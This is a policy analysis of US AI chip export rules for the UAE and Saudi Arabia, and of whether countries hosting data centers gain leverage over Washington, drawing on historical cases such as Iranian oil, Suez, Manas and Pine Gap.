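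A host may not even know which part of the US government it has to satisfy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that a BIS rule written outside BIS was new. The commerce secretary imposed the June controls on Anthropic's models by letter, and Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed them and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

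Stable rules may not suit every host better. The Diffusion Rule published three years of limits, which were low for most countries. A government could at most have doubled its cap by offering security assurances, and its money, energy or military cooperation had no formal value. Poland would have been safer from sudden changes under that system, but the UAE would have had less room to negotiate better terms.

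Case-by-case decisions favour governments that have something else Washington wants. The UAE got its exemption for approved buyers four months before Malaysia got its new licence requirement. The two countries differ in many ways, including how much American officials worry about smuggling, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of money or military ties. But it fits poorly with the idea that hosts earn good treatment by having a large amount of running compute.

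Deals of this kind are also easier to take back. G42's approval to receive chips without a licence expires in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Until then, Abu Dhabi has good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, even though it has more influence there than most hosts.

Unpredictable rules also weaken Washington's threat to withhold chips. A government that expects the rules to change whatever it does has less to lose by taking Chinese tenants or testing Huawei's chips. For now, most hosts would struggle to replace Nvidia, so they are likely to tolerate a lot of uncertainty.

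## What did the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtain from Washington, and why?

From October 2023, companies needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Since July 2026, the Emirati government and G42, the country's main AI company, have been able to buy them without a licence, while Saudi buyers still need one. Both countries plan to host several gigawatts of AI compute, so comparing them helps test whether hosting wins concessions from Washington. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hosting, because both governments also had money to invest and the United States wanted Emirati help in a war.

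### G42 drops Huawei

The controls put G42 in a difficult position because it used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and wanted chips from Nvidia. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed the Huawei equipment to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

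The investment gave G42 an American partner with its own interest in getting chips to Abu Dhabi. But G42 gave up its Chinese supplier without any guarantee of American chips, and removing the equipment didn't end Washington's suspicion. In 2025 the State Department was still hinting at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have been the reason.

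### The May 2025 framework

The US and UAE governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce said that only US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would be able to use the campus's computing power. The UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone from diverting the technology, and both governments promised to improve checks on customers. The Straits Times reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips.

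The best public chip numbers come from a draft of the deal, which would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, according to Fortune (2025). G42 would have received 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would have received the other 400,000. American companies would therefore have held most of the chips, but G42's share could still have reached the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the wider deal. The two sides were still negotiating, so the final numbers may differ.

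The UAE also has to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. If that means investing a dollar in the United States for every dollar invested at home, Stargate UAE would commit the country to about $38 billion of American projects. That is less than 3 percent of the $1.4 trillion the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States, so it can probably afford it.

However, a matching requirement weakens the claim that the UAE is indispensable. The more the UAE builds at home, the more it also pays for capacity in the United States, where an American lab would want to move its work if Abu Dhabi ever cut the power.

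### Six months for a first licence

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule just before the president's visit, but the 2023 licence requirement remained. In October 2025, it approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. G42 responded that it had "gold-standard" security to stop chips from reaching China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Even Microsoft had to meet what Smith called "very strict conditions" for its approvals.

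On November 19, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

Leber and colleagues estimate that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase and 2 percent of the planned campus. The 35,000 chips were about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year, and less than 6 percent of the 600,000 that Humain had said it would get over three years.

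The delay came partly from the Commerce Department, which reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Members of Congress also repeated US intelligence agencies' warnings about the country's ties to China. A giant building site and the president's public support evidently weren't enough to get chips to G42 quickly.

G42 then accepted closer supervision. In February 2026 it built monitoring to US specifications into its own data centers. After the two governments met in March, the State Department promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also acknowledged G42's progress on its "Regulated Technology Environment", which was already operating. G42 and its American partners were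 considering adding a "common operating picture", which usually means a shared display of live information.

By the summer of 2026, G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, given an American executive a board seat and let Washington specify how it monitored its data centers, but it had received only a "first batch" of chips.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

The next concession was much bigger. BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and into A:5, alongside close US allies. For most countries, a place in A:5 means that companies can buy AI chips without a licence. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of buyers. The text in the Federal Register treats them as follows:

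| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips and servers | Other sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Wide exemption |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until April 6, 2027 | No special exemption |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Wide exemption |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | Licence, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No special exemption |
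| State-owned companies and all others | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list | No special exemption, unless BIS adds them |

The last column refers to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which on certain conditions lets approved buyers receive some military items, satellites and industrial equipment without individual licences. Anthropic isn't among the listed companies, though any company can ask BIS to be added. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

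A sale is exempt only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. G42 can therefore own chips that OpenAI uses, but a ministry can't use its exemption to order chips for a state-owned company that lacks approval.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and does not mention the four-to-one split in the 2025 draft. Leber and colleagues conclude that Emirati companies such as G42 can now buy millions of chips. BIS expects the change to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover a great many chips, as the November 2025 approvals did.

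The list also makes it easier for Emirati companies to invest in the United States. Approved companies will have fewer mandatory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

### How could G42 become an American company?

The exemption for G42 and Core42 requires them to become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply for a new approval, according to the rule's introduction. Egan and colleagues give the date as April 10, but the official text has April 6 in both places where it mentions the deadline. April 10 is exactly nine months after the rule took effect, which may explain the error.

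BIS doesn't define a US company in the rule, so G42's status could depend on whether the test is ownership or headquarters. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. But BIS describes the eight exempt American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", and its controls on Chinese companies depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS applied that test to G42, the company wouldn't count as American while its head office stayed in Abu Dhabi, even if Americans owned most of it. A new American subsidiary wouldn't count either, because its parent would still be based in Abu Dhabi.

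The legally binding list is simpler than the introduction. Under the list, the approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the list doesn't mention ownership. Even if G42 became American by any definition, it would still need BIS to act before the deadline. BIS could also extend the approval without a change of ownership.

G42 doesn't seem to have got very far. In September 2026, The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. They were also considering a new US entity, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*. Four months is very little time to sell most of a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

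After a sale, the UAE would still have the same buildings and chips on its territory, but Americans would own most of the company that runs them. Seizing the chips would then hurt American investors more, which slightly strengthens the hostage claim. The sale would also put G42's owners within reach of American courts and sanctions, and make it harder for Abu Dhabi to use the company for its own foreign policy.

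### Construction and deliveries in December 2026

The new rule let G42 order more chips, but it is hard to tell how many have arrived. Stargate UAE still has no confirmed computing power. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the site's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. In November 2025, the two buildings for that capacity were partly built, and there was no clear sign of work on others.

Humain received at least some of its Nvidia chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. According to *Al Eqtisadiah*, the company is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts. Humain can also borrow, but $2.5 billion is still far short of what it needs for the 6 gigawatts it plans. Leber and colleagues also report that Humain executives offered ambitious plans but few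 specifics on a Saudi podcast in May, and that some listeners mocked them online.

### Why did the UAE get more than Saudi Arabia?

The two countries were on almost equal terms until the July rule:

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5 GW campus | More than 6 GW by Humain |
| Chips the main AI company wanted | 100,000 a year | 600,000 over three years |
| Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
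| Chips for that company today | No licence until April 2027 | Licence |
| Chips for the government today | No licence | Licence |

Saudi Arabia plans to host more compute than the UAE but got worse terms from Washington, so the amount each country promised to host can't explain the difference in terms. Neither does the amount already running, since Stargate UAE had no confirmed computing power in July. Leber and colleagues doubt the difference will last, because Saudi Arabia and Israel are likely to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

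Promised compute may still have helped the UAE indirectly. The rule removed limits on American companies that had planned data centers there, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the rule also created revenue opportunities for US companies, particularly in technology. Those companies had good reason to join the UAE in lobbying for the chips, though they would be far less likely to help if it wanted to tax them more.

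Leber and colleagues expect the new rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. They could well be right, but this added influence would come after the chips, so it doesn't explain how the UAE got them.

### Gulf money

Investment better explains the 2025 approvals. The Commerce Department pressed the UAE about its investment pledges before approving the chip exports, which is probably as direct a link as outsiders will see. The July rule also cites Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion, and describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East.

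American AI companies want this money as well. MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

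Money is easier to bargain with than a data center. An investor can pay in stages and withhold the next payment if the other side breaks its promise, without damaging anything the investor already owns. A finished data center stays where it is, and the host mostly hurts itself by closing it.

But Saudi Arabia also has a very large sovereign wealth fund, and its money didn't get it into A:5. Something else must explain why the UAE pulled ahead in 2026.

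### Help in the war with Iran

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, is the most likely reason for what the UAE obtained. Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war started and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major US defense partner in 2016, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, eight months before the two governments announced the campus.

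The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the UAE's new status by citing its role as a defense partner and its support for US interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also mentions the operation, along with decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it backs.

The rule's contents also fit this explanation. BIS made it easier to send military equipment and satellites to the UAE, and it lifted restrictions on support for the country's drone programs. None of this was needed to fill a data center in Abu Dhabi, so the AI chips look like one part of a wider reward to a military partner.

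Official reasons can be incomplete, and the war can't explain anything that happened in 2025. But it does explain why the UAE got so much in July, after its chips had been held up for months. It also gives Abu Dhabi something to bargain with in future, because Washington can build a data center in Texas but can't replace the UAE's location near Iran.

### Could the Gulf states buy from China instead?

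Some supporters of chip exports argue that if the United States doesn't supply the Gulf, China will. Fear of this probably helped the UAE at first. G42's Huawei equipment was a real alternative that Washington wanted it to give up, and the promise to cut AI ties with China was one of the concessions made for the 2025 deal.

The threat to buy from Huawei instead would be much harder to use again. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. The world may add roughly 40 million H100-equivalents in that time, and even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei's output would be below 1.6 million. That wouldn't fill Stargate UAE, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips too.

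A smaller order would be more realistic. Huawei could perhaps supply enough chips for a few ministries, and the UAE might value that as insurance. But buying them would risk the UAE's access to far more Nvidia chips.

China may be no easier to depend on as a supplier. In October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on AI technologies. If they became law and covered what the Gulf states needed, a host that left the American system might need Beijing's permission instead of Washington's.

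The UAE's relationship with China gave Washington a reason to make an offer, but also a reason to attach conditions and delay. American officials feared that China would get access to chips in the Gulf, so they approved exports more slowly.

Investing in France may be a safer way for the Gulf states to diversify their technology partners. MGX recently put more money into a data center near Paris whose main user is the French AI developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Leber and colleagues think both want technology that depends on neither the United States nor China. Neither investment provides a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

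### The Trump family's business ties

Critics explain the concessions by pointing to an Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, officials and entities linked to the UAE bought almost half of the company for half a billion dollars. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also helped found it. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* says that Tahnoon backed the investment and that the administration has since taken at least 10 policy actions that benefit the UAE.

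The special treatment of MGX adds to the suspicion. Tahnoon chairs MGX and controls G42, and BIS promises to look favorably on MGX's applications but gives no reason in the rule. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The Senate report comes from the opposition party, and a list of favorable decisions doesn't show why officials made them. The timing doesn't especially support the critics' case either. G42 still had no chips nine months after the investment, when American companies got their approvals. G42 later got its licence on the same day that Humain got one of the same size, so a stake in World Liberty Financial can hardly have been necessary to get one.

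July is harder to judge because the UAE got something that Saudi Arabia didn't. The war is enough to explain this, but business ties could also have helped the UAE's request reach the right people or made officials less willing to object. Neither would leave much trace in public documents. If private payments played a large part, other middle powers, such as Norway or Canada, couldn't copy the UAE's success by building data centers.

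### What did Washington get?

Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. They see no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They think the administration gave away control over compute, which may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and asked for very little.

The public record mostly supports them. In July the UAE "reaffirmed" its 2025 commitment to matching investments, and by then it had already helped in the war. Its one new promise, to make G42 American, was still unfulfilled in September.

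Defenders of the deal would answer that an ally shouldn't have to offer something separate in return for every concession, and that close partners elsewhere don't need licences for these chips. BIS says the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and BIS keeps an export control officer there. In Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, argues that the change will make AI more secure. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but G42 did accept American monitoring before it got the exemption. The administration may also hope that generous terms will keep an important regional power on its side.

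Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks that being a good partner in the war doesn't mean the UAE can keep a data center secure.

The critics' most specific worry was that Chinese companies could rent computing power in the UAE. The US government had limited this through conditions in its export licences, which buyers exempt from licensing would no longer face. BIS has since dealt with part of the problem through its November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies, which still applies to exempt buyers because the UAE exemptions don't override rules about who uses the chips and for what. But the rule doesn't restore the old licences' other security conditions, which matter more for protecting model weights.

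Washington also kept some control over G42 despite the company's "exemption," because BIS can let the approval lapse in April without writing a new rule. The UAE can't withdraw its own concessions as easily. It could slow its American investments, but it can't quickly recover money already spent there, and G42 would need new equipment to return to Huawei.

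## What do oil concessions, canals, pipelines and military bases show about host leverage?

The UAE won its concessions from Washington before its largest data center was running. In oil and mining, hosts have more often got better terms after a foreign company had spent its money and couldn't move the wells or mines. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. If it also applies to data centers, a host that looks weak today should gain leverage as companies build them.

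### The obsolescing bargain

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a mine that will earn $200 million a year after running costs. It could build in several countries, and it needs to keep $150 million a year to justify the investment, so a government that wants the mine can't take more than $50 million a year. Once the mine is open, the company can't get the $1 billion back by leaving. It will stay as long as it earns anything, so the government can now demand almost all of the $200 million.

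*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two other changes that help the host. If the investment turns out very profitable, the original deal starts to look too generous to the foreign investor. Local firms may also learn the business well enough to replace that investor.

Vernon's model fits the nationalizations of the early 1970s quite well, but it fits industries outside oil and mining much less well, and most scholars of international business came to think it was no longer useful. Factories are easier to move than mines, and a company that keeps bringing in new technology gives the host a reason to keep its promises. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign car makers before they entered, because they wanted access to its market. The car makers gained power as they became part of the local economy.

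Even companies in oil and mining could protect themselves. Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry in the 1980s, and foreign oil companies defeated the plan by moving rigs abroad, cancelling investments and getting the US government to help. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Its competitor Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

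### Oil in Iran and Saudi Arabia

Between 1933 and 1948, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, paid Iran £69 million and paid the British government £118 million in taxes, according to *The Oil Issue in Iran* (Painter and Brew, 2023). Iran's finance minister asked for an equal split of the profits, modeled on a 1948 agreement in Venezuela. The company offered a higher royalty per ton but refused most of Iran's other demands. Iran's parliament never ratified the offer, and in March 1951 it voted to nationalize the oil industry.

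The company couldn't move its huge refinery at Abadan, which by Vernon's logic should have put Iran in a strong position, but it could withdraw the people who ran it. Time's *Darkness in Abadan* reported that all but a handful of the 3,500 British oilmen had gone home by that autumn. Iran had expected to hire other foreigners easily but couldn't, according to *Abadan Crisis*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Britain also blockaded Abadan and cut Iran off from its money in British banks.

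When Iran nationalized its oil industry, its output fell from 242 million barrels in 1950 to 10.6 million in 1952. Foreign companies pumped more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, so their customers hardly noticed. The output figures come from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), which still celebrates the nationalization. In August 1953, the United States and Britain helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq.

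A group of Western companies took over production the next year and split the profits equally with Iran, as the finance minister had wanted in 1949. The British company held 40 percent of the group. Iran had therefore done real damage to the company but had lost far more itself.

Saudi Arabia moved much more slowly. In January 1973 it acquired 25 percent of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, and it later raised its stake to 60 percent and then, in 1980, to 100 percent, according to AramcoWorld's *A Kingdom and a Company*. Aramco kept operating throughout and trained Saudis for senior jobs.

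The Saudi government had already founded a state company, Petromin, in 1962 to eventually replace Aramco (Hertog, 2008, *Petromin*). Petromin had more than 3,000 employees by 1970, but many seemed underqualified, its exploration results were disappointing, and most of its mining projects never took off. Hertog attributes Aramco's survival partly to rivalries among Saudi princes and officials, so the gradual approach was less planned than it now looks.

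The Saudis also had better timing. Oil was scarce in 1973 and other producers were taking over their own fields, so the companies couldn't pump more in neighboring countries, as they had in 1951.

### The Suez Canal and Ukraine's pipelines

In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. The company belonged mainly to the British government and French investors, and many in London and Paris thought Egypt couldn't run the canal without foreign pilots. Most of those pilots left in September, but Egyptians and new recruits from other countries kept the ships moving.

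Britain, France and Israel then invaded. Egypt sank ships to block the canal, and the United States forced Britain to stop by withholding financial support while the pound was falling. The canal reopened in 1957 under Egyptian control, and Egypt later compensated the shareholders.

Egypt succeeded where Iran had failed partly because piloting ships was easier to learn than running a giant refinery, and because ships had no good alternative route. Egypt also needed the United States to turn against the invasion. Shipowners later found an alternative when the 1967 war closed the canal for eight years, using much larger tankers to carry oil around Africa.

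Ukraine's experience shows how a host can lose its leverage by using it. In the early 2000s, about four fifths of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine, which helped Kyiv get cheap gas and hold out in disputes over unpaid bills. In January 2009, one of these disputes stopped deliveries through Ukraine for about two weeks.

Russia and some of its customers paid for pipelines that bypassed Ukraine. The first Nord Stream pipeline, under the Baltic Sea, opened in 2011, and TurkStream, under the Black Sea, followed in 2020. When Ukraine let the last transit contract expire on January 1, 2025, the country was carrying about 15 billion cubic meters of Russian gas a year, down from more than 100 billion in the mid-2000s. Russia still lost sales, but most of Europe no longer depended on the route.

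### American military bases

Portugal is one of the clearest examples in *Base Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Cooley's study of how governments use the American bases on their soil. In 1961 the United States backed a UN resolution calling for reform in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, threatened to curtail American access to bases in the Azores, a mid-Atlantic archipelago. The Pentagon didn't want to lose them, and by early 1962 the White House had changed its position. Portugal then left the status of the bases unsettled for the rest of the decade to keep up the pressure.

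Ferdinand Marcos had similar success in the Philippines, where the United States muted its criticism of his rule and increased its aid. By 1991 Marcos was gone, and the bases mattered less because the Soviet threat had faded and a volcano had covered one of the two main bases in ash. For the other, Subic Bay, the United States offered $203 million a year for most of a ten-year lease, less than a quarter of what the Philippines had asked for, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases*.

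The Philippine Senate rejected the lease for U.S. bases by 12 votes to 11, against the president's wishes, and the last American ship left in November 1992. The Pentagon had spent years planning for a withdrawal and could move much of the ship repair work to Guam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippines Vote Perils U.S. Bases* (1991).

Domestic politics mattered here as well as the failed attempt to get more money. Brown and Dulay argue in *Barracks and barricades* (2020) that a weaker communist insurgency had left senators freer to put sovereignty first. Cooley adds that new democracies often turn against bases that a dictator had agreed to.

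Kyrgyzstan raised the annual rent for Manas, an airport that American forces used for the war in Afghanistan, from $2 million to $17.4 million in 2006 and $60 million in 2009. The first increase followed Uzbekistan's decision to expel American forces from its base, which left Washington with fewer alternatives. But in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Cooley attributes the Kyrgyz demands mainly to domestic politics, since a new president was challenging his predecessor's deals.

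The second increase came after that president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, announced on a visit to Moscow that he would close the base. At the same meeting, Russia offered $1.7 billion for a hydroelectric project, $450 million for the budget and the cancellation of a $180 million debt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (2009). The US defense secretary, Robert Gates, called Manas important but "not irreplaceable", and four months later the United States had a new agreement at more than three times the old rent.

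Russia won in the end. It agreed to write off nearly $500 million of Kyrgyz debt in 2012, and the next year parliament voted 91 to 5 to close the base, according to The Moscow Times (2013). American forces left in 2014. Kyrgyzstan had been able to charge more for the base because it could turn to another great power, but Cooley thought the closure made it a Russian "client state", according to PONARS Eurasia's *Kyrgyzstan Is Entering a New Era as a Russian Client State*. Much of the American money had gone to the families of Kyrgyz presidents. By 2010, the Bakiyev family was making $8 million a month from fuel sales to the base, according to The Diplomat's *Kyrgyzstan-US Relations* (2024).

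### Turkey in 1975 and 2003

In February 1975, Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey for using American weapons in its invasion of Cyprus. Turkey responded by taking over 21 American installations that had about 5,000 staff, but it let their NATO work continue. *Middle Power Agency* (Cebeci, 2026) credits this pressure with getting the embargo partly lifted that October and ended in 1978.

Turkey had things Washington needed, including intelligence sites near the Soviet Union. But Presidents Ford and Carter also wanted the embargo lifted, and their administrations lobbied Congress intensely (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Even with that help, Turkey waited more than three years for the embargo to end. It got its best terms in 1980, after the Iranian revolution, which Turkey did not cause, had deprived the United States of its listening posts in Iran.

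Turkey's refusal to let American troops cross its territory in 2003 made the Iraq war harder for the United States but didn't prevent it. Washington wanted to send 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and offered a $6 billion aid package. In the Turkish parliament, the motion fell three votes short of the 267 it needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* attributes the defeat to public opposition, an inexperienced ruling party and a military that withheld its support. The United States invaded from the south instead. Turkey later opened its airspace, and Washington promised it a smaller package of $1 billion.

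### Influence without threats at Pine Gap

In 1966, Australia and the United States agreed to build Pine Gap, a ground station near Alice Springs for American spy satellites. The United States would struggle to replace it quickly, because the satellites need a station within view and the remote desert protects their signals from eavesdroppers. But Australia couldn't do much with the station without the American satellites.

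Australian governments have mostly used their position to gain a larger role in the operation. Australians make up about half the staff and have held more of the senior jobs since the 1980s. Australia also gets access to intelligence it couldn't collect itself, and its government insists on knowing about and agreeing to what happens there.

It is hard to find a major American decision that Australia reversed by threatening to close Pine Gap. Australia still benefits considerably from hosting it, and those benefits have lasted much longer than the rent Kyrgyzstan received for hosting an American base. A country that hosts AI clusters could ask for similar benefits, such as senior posts for local staff or a right to inspect the security arrangements.

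### What decided the cases

The table compares the cases by whether the foreign side could replace the asset, who controlled the inputs and skills, whether the host could run it alone, and what domestic politics encouraged.

| Case | Replaceable? | Inputs and skills | Could the host run it alone? | Domestic politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1951 | Yes, with neighbors' oil | British company | No | Strong pressure to nationalize | Boycott and coup, then an equal profit split |
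| Saudi Arabia, 1973–80 | Not quickly | Aramco, with more and more Saudis | Increasingly | Rulers could go slowly | Full ownership |
| Suez, 1956 | Only by a longer route | Foreign pilots, whom Egypt replaced | Yes | Strong support for Nasser | Egypt kept the canal |
| Philippines, 1991 | Mostly | United States | Only for other uses | Senate against the lease, president for it | US forces left |
| Manas, 2005–14 | Yes, at a cost | United States | Only as an airport | New leaders attacked old deals | Rent rose thirtyfold, then the base closed |
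| Turkey, 1975 | Not easily | United States | Not the intelligence work | Anger at the embargo | Embargo ended after three years |
| Turkey, 2003 | Yes, from the south | United States | Not relevant | Public opposed the war | Turkey lost the $6 billion package |
| Ukraine's gas transit | Yes, over many years | Russian gas, Ukrainian pipelines | Pipelines yes, gas no | Cheap gas was popular | Early gains, then new routes |
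| Pine Gap | Only slowly | American satellites, shared staff | No | Main parties in favor | Intelligence and senior posts |

Whether the other side could replace the asset best explains how much leverage hosts had. Hosts did well when the other side had no alternative, as at Suez and in the Azores, even if that didn't last. Being able to run the asset alone matters a great deal to a host that wants to take it over, as Iran found, but much less to one that only wants to deny others its use.

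Domestic politics can make a threat more believable, because a leader who has promised voters to expel foreigners can't easily back down. Domestic politics can also push a host into a fight that does it more harm than good. The table covers well-known disputes, though, and many other hosts have quietly received rent or protection for decades, so it probably makes hosting look more dramatic than it usually is.

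### A bargain that starts again with every set of chips

AI clusters give their hosts little leverage by most of these tests. A company can replace a lost site within about three years, and no middle power is near Leicht's benchmark of 5 percent of world compute. American companies and their suppliers control the chips and the best models. A host could run the machines for a while with its own engineers and an open-weight model, which is more than Iran managed at the Abadan refinery. But it couldn't replace the machines with equally good ones.

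The biggest difference between a data center and an oil field is that a data center's investor has to keep paying. Epoch AI estimates Stargate UAE's cost at $37.9 billion, and about 80 percent of a data center's cost is equipment. The table shows how much an owner would have left to lose, in billions of dollars, if the equipment lost its value evenly over four years and everything else over twenty.

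| Time since opening | Equipment | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 30.3 | 7.6 | 37.9 |
| Two years | 15.2 | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Four years, before new chips | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Four years, after new chips | 30.3 | 6.1 | 36.4 |

The host is strongest just after a delivery of chips and weakest just before the next one, when the operator can ask for lower taxes or put its next chips in another country. Suppose a host normally collects $300 million a year in tax and demands an extra $1 billion soon after the site opens. If the operator pays but leaves after four years, the host loses $2.4 billion in tax over the following eight years, unless it finds another tenant.

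Chips may lose their value more slowly than this. Google is still running seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, according to analysts quoted by Fortune (2025), and the chip shortage of 2026 makes old machines worth keeping. However, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) puts a chip's competitive life at the frontier at one or two years, and CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that much faster new chips make three-year-old ones obsolete even if they still work.

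If the equipment lasted eight years, the owner would still have about $21 billion to lose after four, so the host would have leverage for longer. But older chips mostly do inference, which the operator can move more easily than training, so the host's leverage wouldn't grow as much as the owner's potential loss.

Land, buildings and power connections are better assets for a host than chips, because they outlast several sets of chips. The Phillips-Robins model, published by Carnegie Endowment (2026), implies that companies should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a data center a year sooner. A host with an empty building and a working grid connection could therefore charge a lot for that speed. It could charge more to a lab that suddenly needed more compute than to its existing tenant, which can plan a move years ahead.

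Ownership can also reverse the positions in Vernon's bargain. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI expects, an Emirati company will have sunk the money and OpenAI will be able to leave when its contract ends.

### Where the comparisons break down

Iran may be too pessimistic an example, because many oil producers did take control of their industries in the 1970s, after they had trained more of their own people and the market had tightened. Compute hosts could gain similar control if they had a second supplier of good chips. For now, though, a state that seizes a cluster gets machines that are already going out of date, whereas oil keeps its value in the ground.

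A canal is valuable because of its location, which is true of very few data centers. Internet traffic can go around the Gulf with a delay that most users wouldn't notice. The closest thing to a canal is probably a large supply of spare electricity, which could be a bottleneck for some years, but many countries have some to offer.

Ukraine lay between Russia and its customers, while most AI hosts are at one end of the connection. Russia also needed years to build new pipelines, and an AI company could move its work sooner. Ukraine's case is therefore more useful as a warning about using leverage than as a measure of how long a host's leverage would last.

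Military bases differ from AI data centers because a government runs them for its own security and can defend them with its own troops. AI companies answer to shareholders and can leave a country without military approval. But the Azores case suggests one way that hosting AI compute could give a country leverage. Salazar got what he wanted because the Pentagon pressed the White House on his behalf, and Microsoft or OpenAI could do the same for a host whose data centers they badly needed.

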